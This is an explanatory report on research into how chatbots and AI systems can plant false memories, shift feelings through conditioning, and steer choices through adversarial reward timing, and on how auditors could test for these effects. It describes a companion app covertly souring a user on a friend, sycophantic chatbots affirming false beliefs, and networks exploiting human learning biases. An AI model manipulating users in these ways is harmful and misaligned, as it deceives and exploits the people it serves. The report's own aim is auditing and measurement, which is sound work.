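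Participants then answered questions about the original photographs. The results below are for the 12 photographs that had an edited version. The remaining answers were "unsure".

| What people saw second | False memories | Correct memories |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% |
| Videos of original photographs | 23.7% | 58.2% |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% |
| Videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% |

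The edits therefore replaced some correct memories rather than just making people say yes more often. The researchers had also balanced the questions between details they had added and details they had removed. People who saw videos of edited photographs were also more confident in their false memories, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 in the control group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found no clear differences between the groups on the 12 unedited photographs, so it is unlikely that one group simply had worse memories.

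The second set carried a label that described the pictures as AI-enhanced, and people formed false memories anyway. Every group saw the label, so the experiment did not test whether it reduced false memories. The label also did not tell people what had changed. One that did, such as "the original photograph contained no military vehicle", might work better.

### How far these results reach

The same MIT group ran all three experiments. The MIT Media Lab overview of them claims that AI systems have "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". The experiments can't support "unprecedented", because none of them compared an AI system with a skilled human interviewer. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a social robot that gave people wrong information influenced their memories about as much as a human did.

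The experiments also tested memory of a film, an article and a set of photographs, which had no personal importance to the participants. Most of the false details were minor, such as the colour of a robber's hoodie. A person's memory of whether a friend apologised may be harder to change. But a companion app can bring up that apology every evening for a month, which is longer than any conversation in these experiments lasted. The two newer experiments tested memory only on the same day. It is therefore unclear whether the figures are too high or too low for everyday life.

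Some participants may also have reported false details that they didn't remember. *The misinformation effect* (2026) describes a replication, without AI, of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues. The replication confirmed that misinformation affects people's answers, but the paper attributes part of the effect to demand, participants' tendency to give the answer they think the researchers want. Demand could plausibly have affected the robbery study too. If a "police chatbot" has just told someone that the records mention a tattoo, they may report one out of deference.

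Researchers can reduce the problem by warning people before the memory test that some of what they learned after the event was wrong. They can also ask whether each detail came from the film, the conversation, both or neither. If people still say they saw the tattoo in the film, this is much better evidence of a false memory than a simple yes.

### Planting, error and agreement

In all three experiments, the researchers chose the falsehoods and made sure that participants encountered them. The results show what could happen if a company or an intruder set up a chatbot to plant false details. They do not show how often an ordinary chatbot accidentally changes people's memories, or what happens when it agrees with a user's own mistake. An auditor needs a different test for each of these situations.

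The harm from ordinary errors depends on how often the chatbot makes them and how often people adopt them. Suppose a chatbot misstates a detail in 5 per cent of conversations about past events, and each error adds 25 percentage points to the chance that the user misremembers the detail. The chatbot would then cause about one false memory in every 80 such conversations (0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125). The 25-point figure is close to the first-day excess in the robbery study and is probably too high for a single remark that the chatbot does not go on to confirm.

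To measure a system's effect on memory properly, an auditor has to test the product as its users receive it. Nobody knows in advance which errors the product will make, so the auditor reads the conversations, marks every false statement it made about the event, and includes those statements in the memory test. People in the control group must answer the same questions.

Several recent studies come closer to ordinary use. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI-generated police report affects people's memory of a domestic-violence incident, and whether safeguards can help. Its 432 participants first read an accurate summary of the incident. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) reports that questions written by a language model drew more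 correct details per question from children who had seen a staged event, but also more errors about its central details.

Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, let people use GPT-4 much as they would at home. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second security video of an apparent robbery and, 15 minutes later, wrote a witness statement with the chatbot's help. Thirteen used ordinary GPT-4, and the other 15 used a version that followed a protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, which asks open questions such as "What colour was the car?" and avoids leading ones such as "Was the car red?" An hour after writing the statement, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video.

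The two groups' scores were almost identical, at 24.2 out of 50. Someone guessing on every yes-or-no question would average 25, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Zhou and colleagues did find that people who had used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly. People who felt they had a clear understanding of the event also tended to score better, but only among users of the guided version. These findings need repeating with more people, because the groups were small, the researchers made many comparisons, and the difference in judgements was only just statistically significant. No group wrote a statement without AI, so the study can't show whether either version made memory better or worse.

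Agreement with a user's own mistake is harder to notice, because the chatbot introduces nothing false. Suppose Ines already believes, wrongly, that Tom left the café without apologising. When she tells the app this, it replies that it must have hurt. The app can't know what happened, but its reply makes her version sound settled.

Chan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, can entrench false memories. Lucy Osler of the University of Exeter makes a similar argument in a philosophical analysis described in Neuroscience News' *When AI Becomes a Co-Author of Your Delusions*. She examines cases in which chatbots affirmed users' false beliefs and then built on them. Such cases don't establish how often this happens or whether the users would have kept their beliefs anyway.

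An experiment could test whether a chatbot reinforces people's mistaken memories by agreeing with them. Before people talked with the chatbot, researchers would ask them to recall an event and would record their mistakes. They would then randomly assign people to a chatbot that agreed with those mistakes or one that took no position. A week later, they would measure how many of the mistakes remained and how confident people were. The robbery study does not isolate the effect of agreement, because its false details came from the researchers' questions and its chatbot both confirmed wrong answers and disputed right ones.

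The chatbot's side of such an exchange is easier to test. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests chatbots that store information about their users. Some of its questions casually mention a past conversation that never happened, to see whether the chatbot plays along or makes clear that it has no such information. A high failure rate would show that a product readily confirms invented memories, but finding out whether this changes what people remember would still require an experiment with human participants.

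### From a group to a single memory

A trial can show that a chatbot increases false memories without showing which of one person's memories are false, or which of the false ones the chatbot caused. If someone in the robbery study talked with the generative chatbot and then reported that the robbers came by car, the film would show that the memory was false, but not that the chatbot caused it. The control group accepted 10.8 per cent of the false details without any chatbot. Assuming the chatbot only added false memories, about 30 per cent of the false memories in its group would have occurred anyway (10.8 ÷ 36.4). A week later, the figure was 55 per cent (20.4 ÷ 36.8). At that point, any given false memory in the chatbot group was more likely than not to be one the person would have had without the chatbot, even though the chatbot had clearly increased the total.

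Outside the laboratory, there is often no recording of the event, so nobody knows whether a memory is false. Suppose a chatbot asks a witness about 100 details that were part of an event and 100 that were not, and the witness later reports 80 of the true details and 36 of the false ones. Then 36 of the 116 reported details, or 31 per cent, are false. At the control group's rate, the witness would have reported only 11 false details, and 12 per cent of the reported details would have been false. A court that knew this would have good reason to be more careful with everything the witness reported, but it still could not tell which details to reject.

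Knowing more about a person helps only a little in judging whether their memory has been changed. In the robbery study, people with less experience of chatbots accepted more false details, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. In the photograph study, younger people were slightly more susceptible, while people's ratings of their own memory and their distrust of official information made no clear difference. A person's confidence in a memory is a better guide on average, but people who saw videos of edited photographs were fairly sure of many things they had never seen in the originals.

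Some brain imaging studies have found differences between true and false memories. Chan and colleagues summarise several that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that indicate where the brain is more active. Slotnick and Schacter found that early visual areas, which process basic features of what the eyes see, were more active when people recognised abstract shapes correctly than when they recognised them falsely. Stark, Okado and Loftus also found differences in early visual and auditory areas. This is probably because remembering something partly reactivates the sensory areas that first processed it. Okado and Stark found differences even before people's memories were tested, while they were watching the original event and receiving misinformation about it.

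These findings help explain how false memories form, but they are averages over many memories and many people. Chan and colleagues note that the signals for true and false memories are very similar. Brain activity also varies each time someone remembers something, which can easily hide a small average difference when there is only one memory to examine. Laboratory researchers can calibrate their measurements because they know which answers are wrong, but nobody could calibrate a scan of Ines remembering the café this way. Chan and colleagues add that scanning is too expensive, slow and dependent on special equipment to be practical outside the laboratory.

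Better scanners would not entirely solve the problem. If someone saw a photograph edited to make a woman smile, a scan could correctly show that the memory of her smile came from sight without revealing which photograph it came from. Similarly, Ines may have pictured Tom leaving in silence so often while typing to the app that the image is now vivid. At best, a scan could give some indication of how she formed that image, so an auditor would still need Tom's text message to find out whether he apologised.

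## Testing whether a system has changed how people feel about what they remember correctly

Ines may remember the quarrel accurately, including Tom's apology, and still have grown colder towards him because of the app. To detect this, an auditor has to measure feelings separately from recall. There is good evidence that one can change without the other.

### Knowing the facts without the feeling

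Some of the clearest evidence that people learn facts and emotional reactions separately comes from patients with rare brain damage. *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) reports tests of classical conditioning in three such patients, with certain sights and sounds as the signals. A patient with damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, which helps people learn what to fear, learned which sights and sounds were signals but never developed the usual bodily reactions to them. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for remembering facts and events, reacted to the signals but did not learn which ones they were. The third patient had damage to both structures and learned neither the facts nor the reactions.

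The second patient found bodily reactions easier to learn than facts, so it is unlikely that the first patient had trouble with them simply because they are harder to learn. But the study tested only three patients, and a reaction to a simple signal is very different from a feeling about a friend.

In *Beyond extinction*, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009) seemed to produce a similar split in healthy people by giving them propranolol, a common heart drug. Animal studies had suggested that recalling a fear makes the memory unstable until the brain stores it again, which researchers call reconsolidation. Propranolol appeared to disrupt this process in rats.

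The experiment lasted three days and involved 60 people in three equal groups. On the first day, they saw pictures of spiders, and one picture came with electric shocks. Kindt and colleagues played sudden loud noises during the pictures and measured how hard people blinked, since people startle more when afraid. They also asked people how strongly they expected a shock. On the second day, one group took propranolol and another took a placebo, and both then saw the feared picture once more. The third group took propranolol without seeing the picture.

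On the third day, people who had taken the drug and seen the picture no longer blinked harder at the feared spider than at the control picture. Further shocks did not bring the fear back. The other two groups still showed fear. However, the drug did not change how strongly people expected a shock. People in the first group still knew which spider had come with shocks, but Kindt and colleagues wrote that this knowledge "no longer produced emotional effects".

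### The trouble with the drug studies

Other researchers have often failed to find this effect, and so has Kindt's own laboratory. In *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* (2014), a very similar experiment with 44 people, the drug did not reduce fear. In *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (2017), people who took propranolol feared the signal they had been reminded of as much as one they had not been reminded of, although the fear learning in that experiment was weak. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues could not replicate one of the laboratory's later studies in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022), but they warn that their own result is not straightforward to interpret either. Elsewhere, Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues reported effects that did not last in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*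 (2019).

*Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* (2016) shows how easily such an experiment can mislead. Propranolol did not erase the fear, but the results from people who took it looked as if it had. They reacted no more to the fear signal they had been reminded of than to a harmless one, and more strongly to a fear signal they had not been reminded of. Comparison with the placebo group showed that the difference between the two fear signals came from a stronger reaction to the second, not from erasing fear of the first.

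Other studies report positive results. In *Pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear is time and sleep dependent* (2018), fear fell sharply over a week in 15 people who took propranolol, but rose in 15 who took nadolol, a drug with similar effects on blood pressure and heart rate. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* (2020) also reports success, with groups of 14 to 16 people. Results outside the laboratory are less encouraging. *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* (2022), a randomised trial in people with a real fear of dental treatment, found no significant difference between the drug and a placebo.

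Propranolol may work only under conditions that researchers can't yet reliably produce, or some of the small positive studies may have been due to chance. Either way, the 2009 experiment doesn't prove that emotion can be removed from a memory. There is still reason to measure facts and feelings separately, because the patients with brain damage showed the same split without a drug. The procedure is still useful to an auditor because it measures what people know and how they react at the same moment and compares both with a placebo group.

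### Changing a feeling by association

A chatbot can repeatedly mention a person alongside pleasant or unpleasant things. This technique, called evaluative conditioning, has much more evidence behind it than propranolol, which a chatbot can't administer.

*Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (Hofmann et al., 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. If people's ratings of a brand typically differ from the average by about 2 points on a 10-point scale (the standard deviation), an effect of this size would move the average by about one point. Effects varied considerably between studies, and chance could not explain most of this variation. Effects were larger when people knew which things had appeared together, and larger when people rated their own liking than when researchers measured it indirectly, for instance through reaction times.

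Psychologists disagree about whether the effect occurs in people who do not notice the pairings. Much of the argument concerns an experiment by Olson and Fazio (2001), who asked people to watch for particular targets in a stream of pictures and words. Among the other items, one cartoon character repeatedly appeared with pleasant things and another with unpleasant ones. People came to prefer the first character, and Olson and Fazio concluded that this could happen without awareness of the pairings.

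Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the experiment with 1,478 people and a preregistered plan. They found a small effect when they excluded people who counted as aware of the pairings under the original rule, but no effect when they used any of three other rules to decide who was aware. The original result therefore replicates only under the original rule, and it is poor evidence for unconscious conditioning because some of the people classed as unaware may have noticed the pairings.

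This dispute matters less for covert influence than it may seem, because influence can stay covert even when someone notices the pattern. Ines could notice that the app tends to mention Tom on bad evenings without realising that this is changing how she feels, or that the company's training has encouraged it. An auditor should therefore ask people what they noticed, but should not assume that noticing the pattern protected them, since those who noticed it changed more in Hofmann and colleagues' results.

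It is harder to say how large the effect would be for a real friend. Many conditioning experiments use things that people have no feelings about beforehand, such as unfamiliar cartoon characters. Ines has known Tom for years and already associates many other things with him, which could weaken the effect of a few dozen unpleasant mentions. But a companion app can keep adding such mentions for months.

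### Rewarding a brain pattern

In two experiments with brain scanners, researchers went further in hiding their purpose, using a technique called decoded neurofeedback. Researchers first scan a person looking at various things and train a program, the decoder, to recognise the brain activity that goes with each. Later, the person tries to earn money by changing their brain activity in any way they like. They earn it when the decoder detects activity that resembles a target pattern, but nobody tells them what the target is.

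Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, used this technique to reduce fear. They trained a decoder to tell red stripes from green ones using activity in the brain's early visual areas. It was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers then taught participants to fear both colours by giving them electric shocks with some of the pictures. They chose one colour as the target and used the other as a control.

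For the next three days, participants saw only grey stripes. After each attempt to change their brain activity, they saw a disc, and a larger disc meant more money. Its size depended on the decoder's estimate of the probability that their brain activity represented the target colour. This estimate averaged 50.2 per cent on the first day, which is about chance, 58.9 per cent on the second and 57.2 per cent on the third, so participants learned to produce the pattern only slightly better than chance.

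On the last day, the researchers gave participants a few shocks to revive the fear and showed them the coloured stripes again. Participants' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, responded less to the target colour than to the control colour. The average difference was about 0.64 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants, calculated from the reported test statistic. Amygdala activity was also lower for the target colour. Participants couldn't say what had determined the size of the disc, and when asked to guess the target colour, they did not do clearly better than chance.

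Comparing two colours in the same person is a strong design, because boredom or getting used to the scanner should affect both. But only 17 people completed the experiment, and the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.018, so the evidence is moderate. The experimenter knew which colour was the target. Participants guessed the target correctly 62.5 per cent of the time, and a larger study might have shown that some of them had some idea which it was.

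In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues raised some people's liking for certain faces and lowered other people's. Participants rated 400 photographs from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained a decoder for each person to estimate these ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the brain. Over three days of training, participants repeatedly saw 15 faces they had rated as neutral and tried to make a disc grow to earn money. For 12 people, the disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for a face they liked, and for another 12, the pattern for a face they disliked.

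Twenty minutes after the training, the first group liked the 15 faces more than before and the second group liked them less. The changes were about 1.4 and 1.0 times the standard deviation of individual changes, again calculated from the reported statistics. Neither group changed its ratings of 15 other neutral faces that weren't in the training. Both groups earned similar amounts, so the money alone can't explain why their ratings moved in opposite directions. People whose brain activity shifted more also tended to change their ratings more.

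Effects this large in groups of 12 often shrink when someone repeats the study with more people. Another group saw the same pictures without the neurofeedback and showed no clear change, but it had only six members. Because the delay was short, we also don't know whether the new preferences lasted until the next morning. Shibata and Mitsuo Kawato, who co-wrote both papers, are inventors on patents related to the technique, so replications by other teams would be especially valuable.

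Both experiments were very different from a conversation with a chatbot. Participants lay in a scanner for several sessions, and the decoder needed data from each participant's brain before rewards could begin. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* (2019) points out that people must first look at the target openly and repeatedly, which is a serious problem if the target terrifies them. Another method estimates the pattern from other people's brains, but it still requires a scanner.

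The experiments suggest that people can work willingly for a reward without knowing what earns it, and end up feeling differently about something. A companion app could reward users with warmth for criticising a friend, and they might not know that the criticism earned it. However, Ines can at least reread what she typed, whereas nobody can inspect the pattern of activity in their own visual cortex.

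### Learning emotional judgements from an AI system

An AI system can change how people judge other people's emotions without using a scanner. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers exaggerated the slight bias, classifying 65 per cent of new sets as "more sad".

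Another 50 people then did the same task. On their own, they showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. Over the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. The proportion of "more sad" first answers rose to 56.3 per cent on average and 61.4 per cent by the final block. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they had learned to see the faces differently and were not simply copying the program.

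People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no clear change, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because people gave more weight to what they thought was an AI system. In a related task about moving dots, people who worked with a biased program and an accurate one said the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally. This mismatch is a good reason not to rely on users' own reports of whether a system has affected them.

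The experiment tested how people judged strangers' expressions, so it doesn't show that the program made anyone sadder or changed how they felt about an event in their own life. It also measured the bias while people were still receiving the program's answers, so it doesn't show whether the bias lasts. The experiment is only indirect evidence about Ines, but a similar effect is plausible. If the app repeatedly describes Tom's messages as cold or resentful, she may start to read his messages that way before the app comments on them.

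Research on sycophancy comes closer to her situation. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. They found that AI systems that agree too readily can make people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. People also trusted and preferred these systems more. But Ines could become less willing to contact Tom because she likes him less or because she is surer that she was right, and an auditor would need to measure these two changes separately.

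Researchers still need to follow people through weeks of chatbot conversations about an event in their own lives and measure both what they remember and how they feel. None of the experiments above did this. Dohnány et al. argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases can reinforce each other over long periods of use, deepening harmful beliefs and isolation, but they offer a theoretical framework without an experimental test. *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, an Oxford Internet Institute research project on how prolonged use of AI changes people's expectations of other humans, describes this as an area researchers know little about.

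### Designing the test

An auditor could fill some of this gap with a low-stakes experiment, using an event that matters a little to the participants and that the researchers can record completely. For example, each participant could plan an outing by text message with two partners, Ben and Carl, both played by actors. Each partner forgets to make a booking, apologises and offers to put it right. The researchers keep all the messages.

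Participants then talk to a companion app every day for four weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, get a version that brings up Ben when they are already upset and is warmest when they criticise him, while the other half get a version that never brings up either partner. Neither version says anything false about what happened. The actors swap roles for half of the participants in each group, so that a difference in the actors' charm can't affect the result. At the end, the researchers explain the experiment and tell everyone that the forgotten bookings were scripted.

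Carl serves the same purpose as the control colour in the fear experiment and the untrained faces in the liking experiment. If the app simply makes people gloomier, they should feel colder towards both partners, but if its mentions of Ben are responsible, the change should mostly be in how they feel about Ben.

The final session has four parts, in this order:

1. Participants rate how warmly they feel towards several people, including Ben and Carl, on a scale from 0 to 100.
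2. They choose whether to work with each partner again on a paid task.
3. They answer 20 questions about what happened in the original messages.
4. They say what they noticed about the app and whether they think it affected them.

The ratings come before the memory questions because going over Ben's apology in detail could soften people's feelings towards him. The questions about the app come last because they reveal what the researchers suspect. Having participants rate several people also makes it less obvious that the study is about Ben, so they are less tempted to give the expected answer.

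Memory should be scored both by the total number of correct answers and by whether people remember the particular facts that should affect their feelings, above all the apology. Someone could answer 19 of the 20 questions correctly and still have forgotten the only fact that makes Ben forgivable. A change in memory would then explain the change in feeling.

If a company is willing to switch the tactic off for a random half of consenting users, researchers could apply the same method to real quarrels. Users would submit the relevant messages soon after a quarrel and name a second friend for comparison. This would test real feelings, but the record would be less complete and the two friends would never be as similar as two actors with the same script.

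### Choosing measures and checking their reliability

Asking people to rate how warmly they feel toward someone is easy and direct, but they can misreport their feelings or not know them. A choice with consequences, such as giving up a paid task to avoid that person, is stronger evidence. However, people may avoid someone they like because they doubt that person's competence.

Bodily measures seem more objective but are harder to interpret. Skin conductance rises with arousal of any kind, so a strong response to Ben's photograph could mean anger or pleasure. Researchers also disagree about what skin conductance measures in fear experiments. *Phase-Synchronized Stimulus Presentation Augments Contingency Knowledge and Affective Evaluation* says that researchers often treat it as a sign of fear that occurs without awareness, whereas *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* describes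 it as closely related to how strongly people expect a shock. If the second view is right, the neurofeedback experiment may have changed people's expectations as well as, or instead of, their fear. Kindt and colleagues distinguished fear from expectation better by measuring the startle reflex and collecting a separate rating of expectation.

Some people also produce no usable data. Koizumi and colleagues excluded six of their 24 participants because those six showed no measurable skin conductance response to the feared colours. An auditor who uses this measure should screen people before assigning them to groups, because excluding them afterwards could leave the two groups with different kinds of people.

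Any measure contains some noise, and an auditor should find out how much. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). A simple way to estimate it is to measure the same people twice, a few days apart, when nothing should have changed, and correlate the two sets of scores.

Noise makes a real effect look smaller. If an app changes people's feelings by *d* standard deviations and the measure has reliability *r*, the expected result is

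observed effect = *d* × √*r*.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (*d*² × *r*).

To detect a true effect of half a standard deviation, a study needs about 79 people per group if its measure has a reliability of 0.8, and about 157 if the reliability is 0.4. Halving the reliability doubles the number of people needed. These reliabilities are only examples, and an auditor should estimate the reliability of the chosen measure for the people being studied.

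Asking more questions often makes a measure more reliable. If a single question about warmth has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four equally good questions has a reliability of 4 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. Adding questions is usually cheaper than recruiting twice as many people. Averaging over more responses matters most for bodily measures, where a researcher may have only a few usable responses per person and where finding no difference may just mean the measure was too noisy to show one.

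### A worked example

In this invented example, 200 people complete the experiment with Ben and Carl, 100 with each version of the app. Before their first conversation with the app, both groups rate their warmth towards Ben at 58 on average. The table below shows the results after four weeks. The last column gives the difference between the groups and its 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

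| Measure | App brings up Ben | App does not | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 20 | 15.1 | 15.2 | −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.6) |
| Remembered Ben's apology | 94% | 95% | −1 point (−7 to 5) |
| Warmth towards Ben | 53 | 62 | −9 (−14.5 to −3.5) |
| Warmth towards Carl | 61 | 62 | −1 (−6.5 to 4.5) |
| Chose to work with Ben again | 41% | 57% | −16 points (−30 to −2) |

If individual warmth ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 100 is 20 × √(2 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times this, or about 5.5 points, either side of −9.

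The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference in correct answers would matter. If the limit was one question out of 20, the whole interval from −0.8 to 0.6 lies within it, which is good evidence that the app had no important effect on overall recall. Showing only that the difference could be due to chance isn't enough to conclude that memory was unchanged, because a very small study would nearly always produce that result.

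The result for the apology is less precise. The app could have made as many as 7 people in 100 forget it. But even if forgetting made each of them 40 points colder towards Ben, the group average would fall by only 2.8 points (0.07 × 40), less than a third of the observed difference. So forgetting the apology can't account for most of the change in feeling.

To check whether the change was specific to Ben, the auditor should subtract each person's warmth towards Carl from their warmth towards Ben and compare the groups on the result. The average is −8 in the group whose app brought up Ben (53 − 61) and 0 in the other (62 − 62). If these individual differences have a standard deviation of 22, the interval for the difference between the groups (−8) runs from about −14 to −2, so the app seems to have affected feelings about Ben in particular. The auditor could not conclude this merely from the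 interval for Ben excluding zero and the interval for Carl including it.

Participants who could choose again were also less likely to choose Ben, which suggests that people will act on the feelings the ratings measure. The 9-point effect is larger than the fall from 58 to 53 because warmth recovered to 62 in the group whose app never mentioned Ben.

These results would show that the tactic changed people's feelings without changing their recall much, but they would not by themselves show that the new feelings were unreasonable. The conversations may have led people to notice, correctly, that Ben took a long time to apologise. The auditor could ask participants to explain their ratings, check those explanations against the original messages, and read the transcripts to see whether the app offered reasons or mainly repeated Ben's name at bad moments. If people who had become colder couldn't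 give a reason, or gave reasons that applied equally to Carl, conditioning would be the more likely explanation.

Suppose all 200 people return three months later without having used the app in the meantime, and warmth towards Ben now averages 57 in one group and 62 in the other. The difference has shrunk from 9 points to 5, but the interval runs from −10.5 to 0.5, so the effect may have disappeared or may have hardly faded at all. To find out, the auditor would need a larger study, sized for the difference expected at the follow-up, which is likely to be smaller than the one on the last day of the conversations.

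## Finding a reward schedule that steers a person's choices

In the invented experiment with Ben and Carl, people's choice of partner was used to check how they felt. A system can also steer choices more directly through operant conditioning, by controlling when it rewards people. Researchers have measured how much timing alone can steer choices, using a game in which both options offer the same number of rewards.

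### Training a system to time rewards

In the game, a person chooses 100 times between a left and a right square on a screen. After each choice, they see a smiley face if they won one US cent and a sad face if they won nothing. Before each choice, a program decides which squares, if any, hold a reward. Its task is to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Rewarding only the target would make this easy, so the program must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the 100 choices.

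Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system for this in three steps.

1. They trained a predictor on existing records of 484 people playing the game. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a running summary of everything that has happened so far. After each choice and its result, it updates the summary and estimates how likely the person is to choose each square next.
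2. They trained a second network, which they call the adversary, to place the rewards. It practised against the predictor over hundreds of thousands of training steps and scored a point whenever the predictor chose the target. Practising on people would have taken far too long.
3. They let the adversary place rewards for 157 new people. The predictor followed each person's real choices, and the adversary used its summary to decide where the next rewards should go.

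These people chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference.

In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target repeatedly at first. Once a player had settled on the target, it placed rewards on the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. Dezfouli and colleagues call this "burning" the unwanted rewards. The adversary then rewarded the target less often, but often enough to keep the player there, and rewarded it more for a while if the player strayed. When a player tended to return to the target after one unsuccessful try at the other square, as some did, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the player had left it.

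The predictor does not need researchers to specify in advance how people learn, an advantage that *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) had already demonstrated. But its accuracy depends on its data. The adversary got the predictor to choose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, more than it achieved with people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can lead players into situations that were rare in the training data, where the predictions are poor.

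Newer models have a related problem. Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a game in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. In some simulated runs, Centaur did not switch its preference as people do. A model can therefore be good at predicting the next choice and still be a poor substitute for a person over a whole game. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) studies predicting an individual's choices across different kinds of task. If that works well, a company could use what it had learned about someone in one setting to start steering them in another.

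### Inducing mistakes and building trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also tried their method on two tasks in which the adversary did not control a simple reward. One tested people's ability to hold back a response. People saw one of two shapes on each of 350 trials and had to press the space bar for the common shape but not for the rare one. The common shape appeared on 90 per cent of trials. The adversary could change when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were.

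The 139 people tested made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, where earlier players had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become more alert. The increase is small, but the adversary had no information about the individual player and used only what it had learned from 770 earlier ones. A company could truthfully say that its product does not adapt to individuals and still exploit a weakness that most people share.

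The other task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units and can invest any number of them with a trustee. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee decides how much to pay back. The adversary acted as the trustee. Its training data came from 232 people, who generally invested more after a generous repayment.

One version of the adversary, which played against 209 people, was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then much less, and kept everything in the last round. Another version, which played against 155 people, was designed to equalize earnings, and it reduced the gap between the two players. For example, if someone invests 10 of their 20 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return about 10, which leaves both with about 20. Developers can use the method for fair or unfair ends, depending on the objective they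 choose. An auditor can't identify a system's objective from early generosity alone, since both versions used it to build trust.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced an academic competition that also uses the game with the two squares. The competition was meant to test whether numerical models of how people choose could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb, such as the rule that first impressions count. Teams could enter a static schedule, which fixes all the rewards in advance, or a dynamic one, which responds to the player's choices. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, so nobody could find the best one by trying them all.

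Dan and Loewenstein first ran simulations with an artificial player that followed Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner estimates the value of each option from experience and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. Under a simple rule that put all the target option's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last, the player chose the target 55 per cent of the time. A static schedule designed with the correct model raised this to 64 per cent, and a dynamic one to 70 per cent. Schedules designed with the wrong model reached only 52 or 53 per cent, less than the simple rule, so a precise model helps only if it describes the player accurately.

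The competition tested 3,521 people, each with one schedule. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) designed the winning algorithm around the idea that people like regularity, and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. As long as a player kept choosing the target, the algorithm rewarded them in a regular pattern with gradually longer gaps. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only after they committed to the target again. The algorithm placed most of the other option's rewards where the player was unlikely to find them and left any remaining ones for the final trials.

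Two nearly identical versions of this algorithm produced target choices 70.4 and 69.2 per cent of the time, or 69.8 per cent overall. They beat the best static schedule, which was the same for everyone, by about five percentage points, so even that schedule reached roughly 65 per cent.

Players wanted to win as much as possible, but those who faced the winning algorithm did no better than if they had chosen at random. Among them, those who chose the target between 40 and 60 per cent of the time won 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. A simple explanation is that people who kept trying both options were more likely to find the rewards left for the end. However, the researchers did not assign people to be more or less biased, so other differences between the players could also have contributed.

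A biased player may still have been reasoning well. Players often found nothing when they tried the other option, so they had reason to think the target was better, but the algorithm had made their experience unrepresentative.

The organisers and the winners draw different conclusions from the competition. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape choices. Technion UK (2025) reports that the best schedule came from a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, including following trends and repeating the previous choice. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues reply, in effect, that their algorithm used a psychological rule and beat every other entry.

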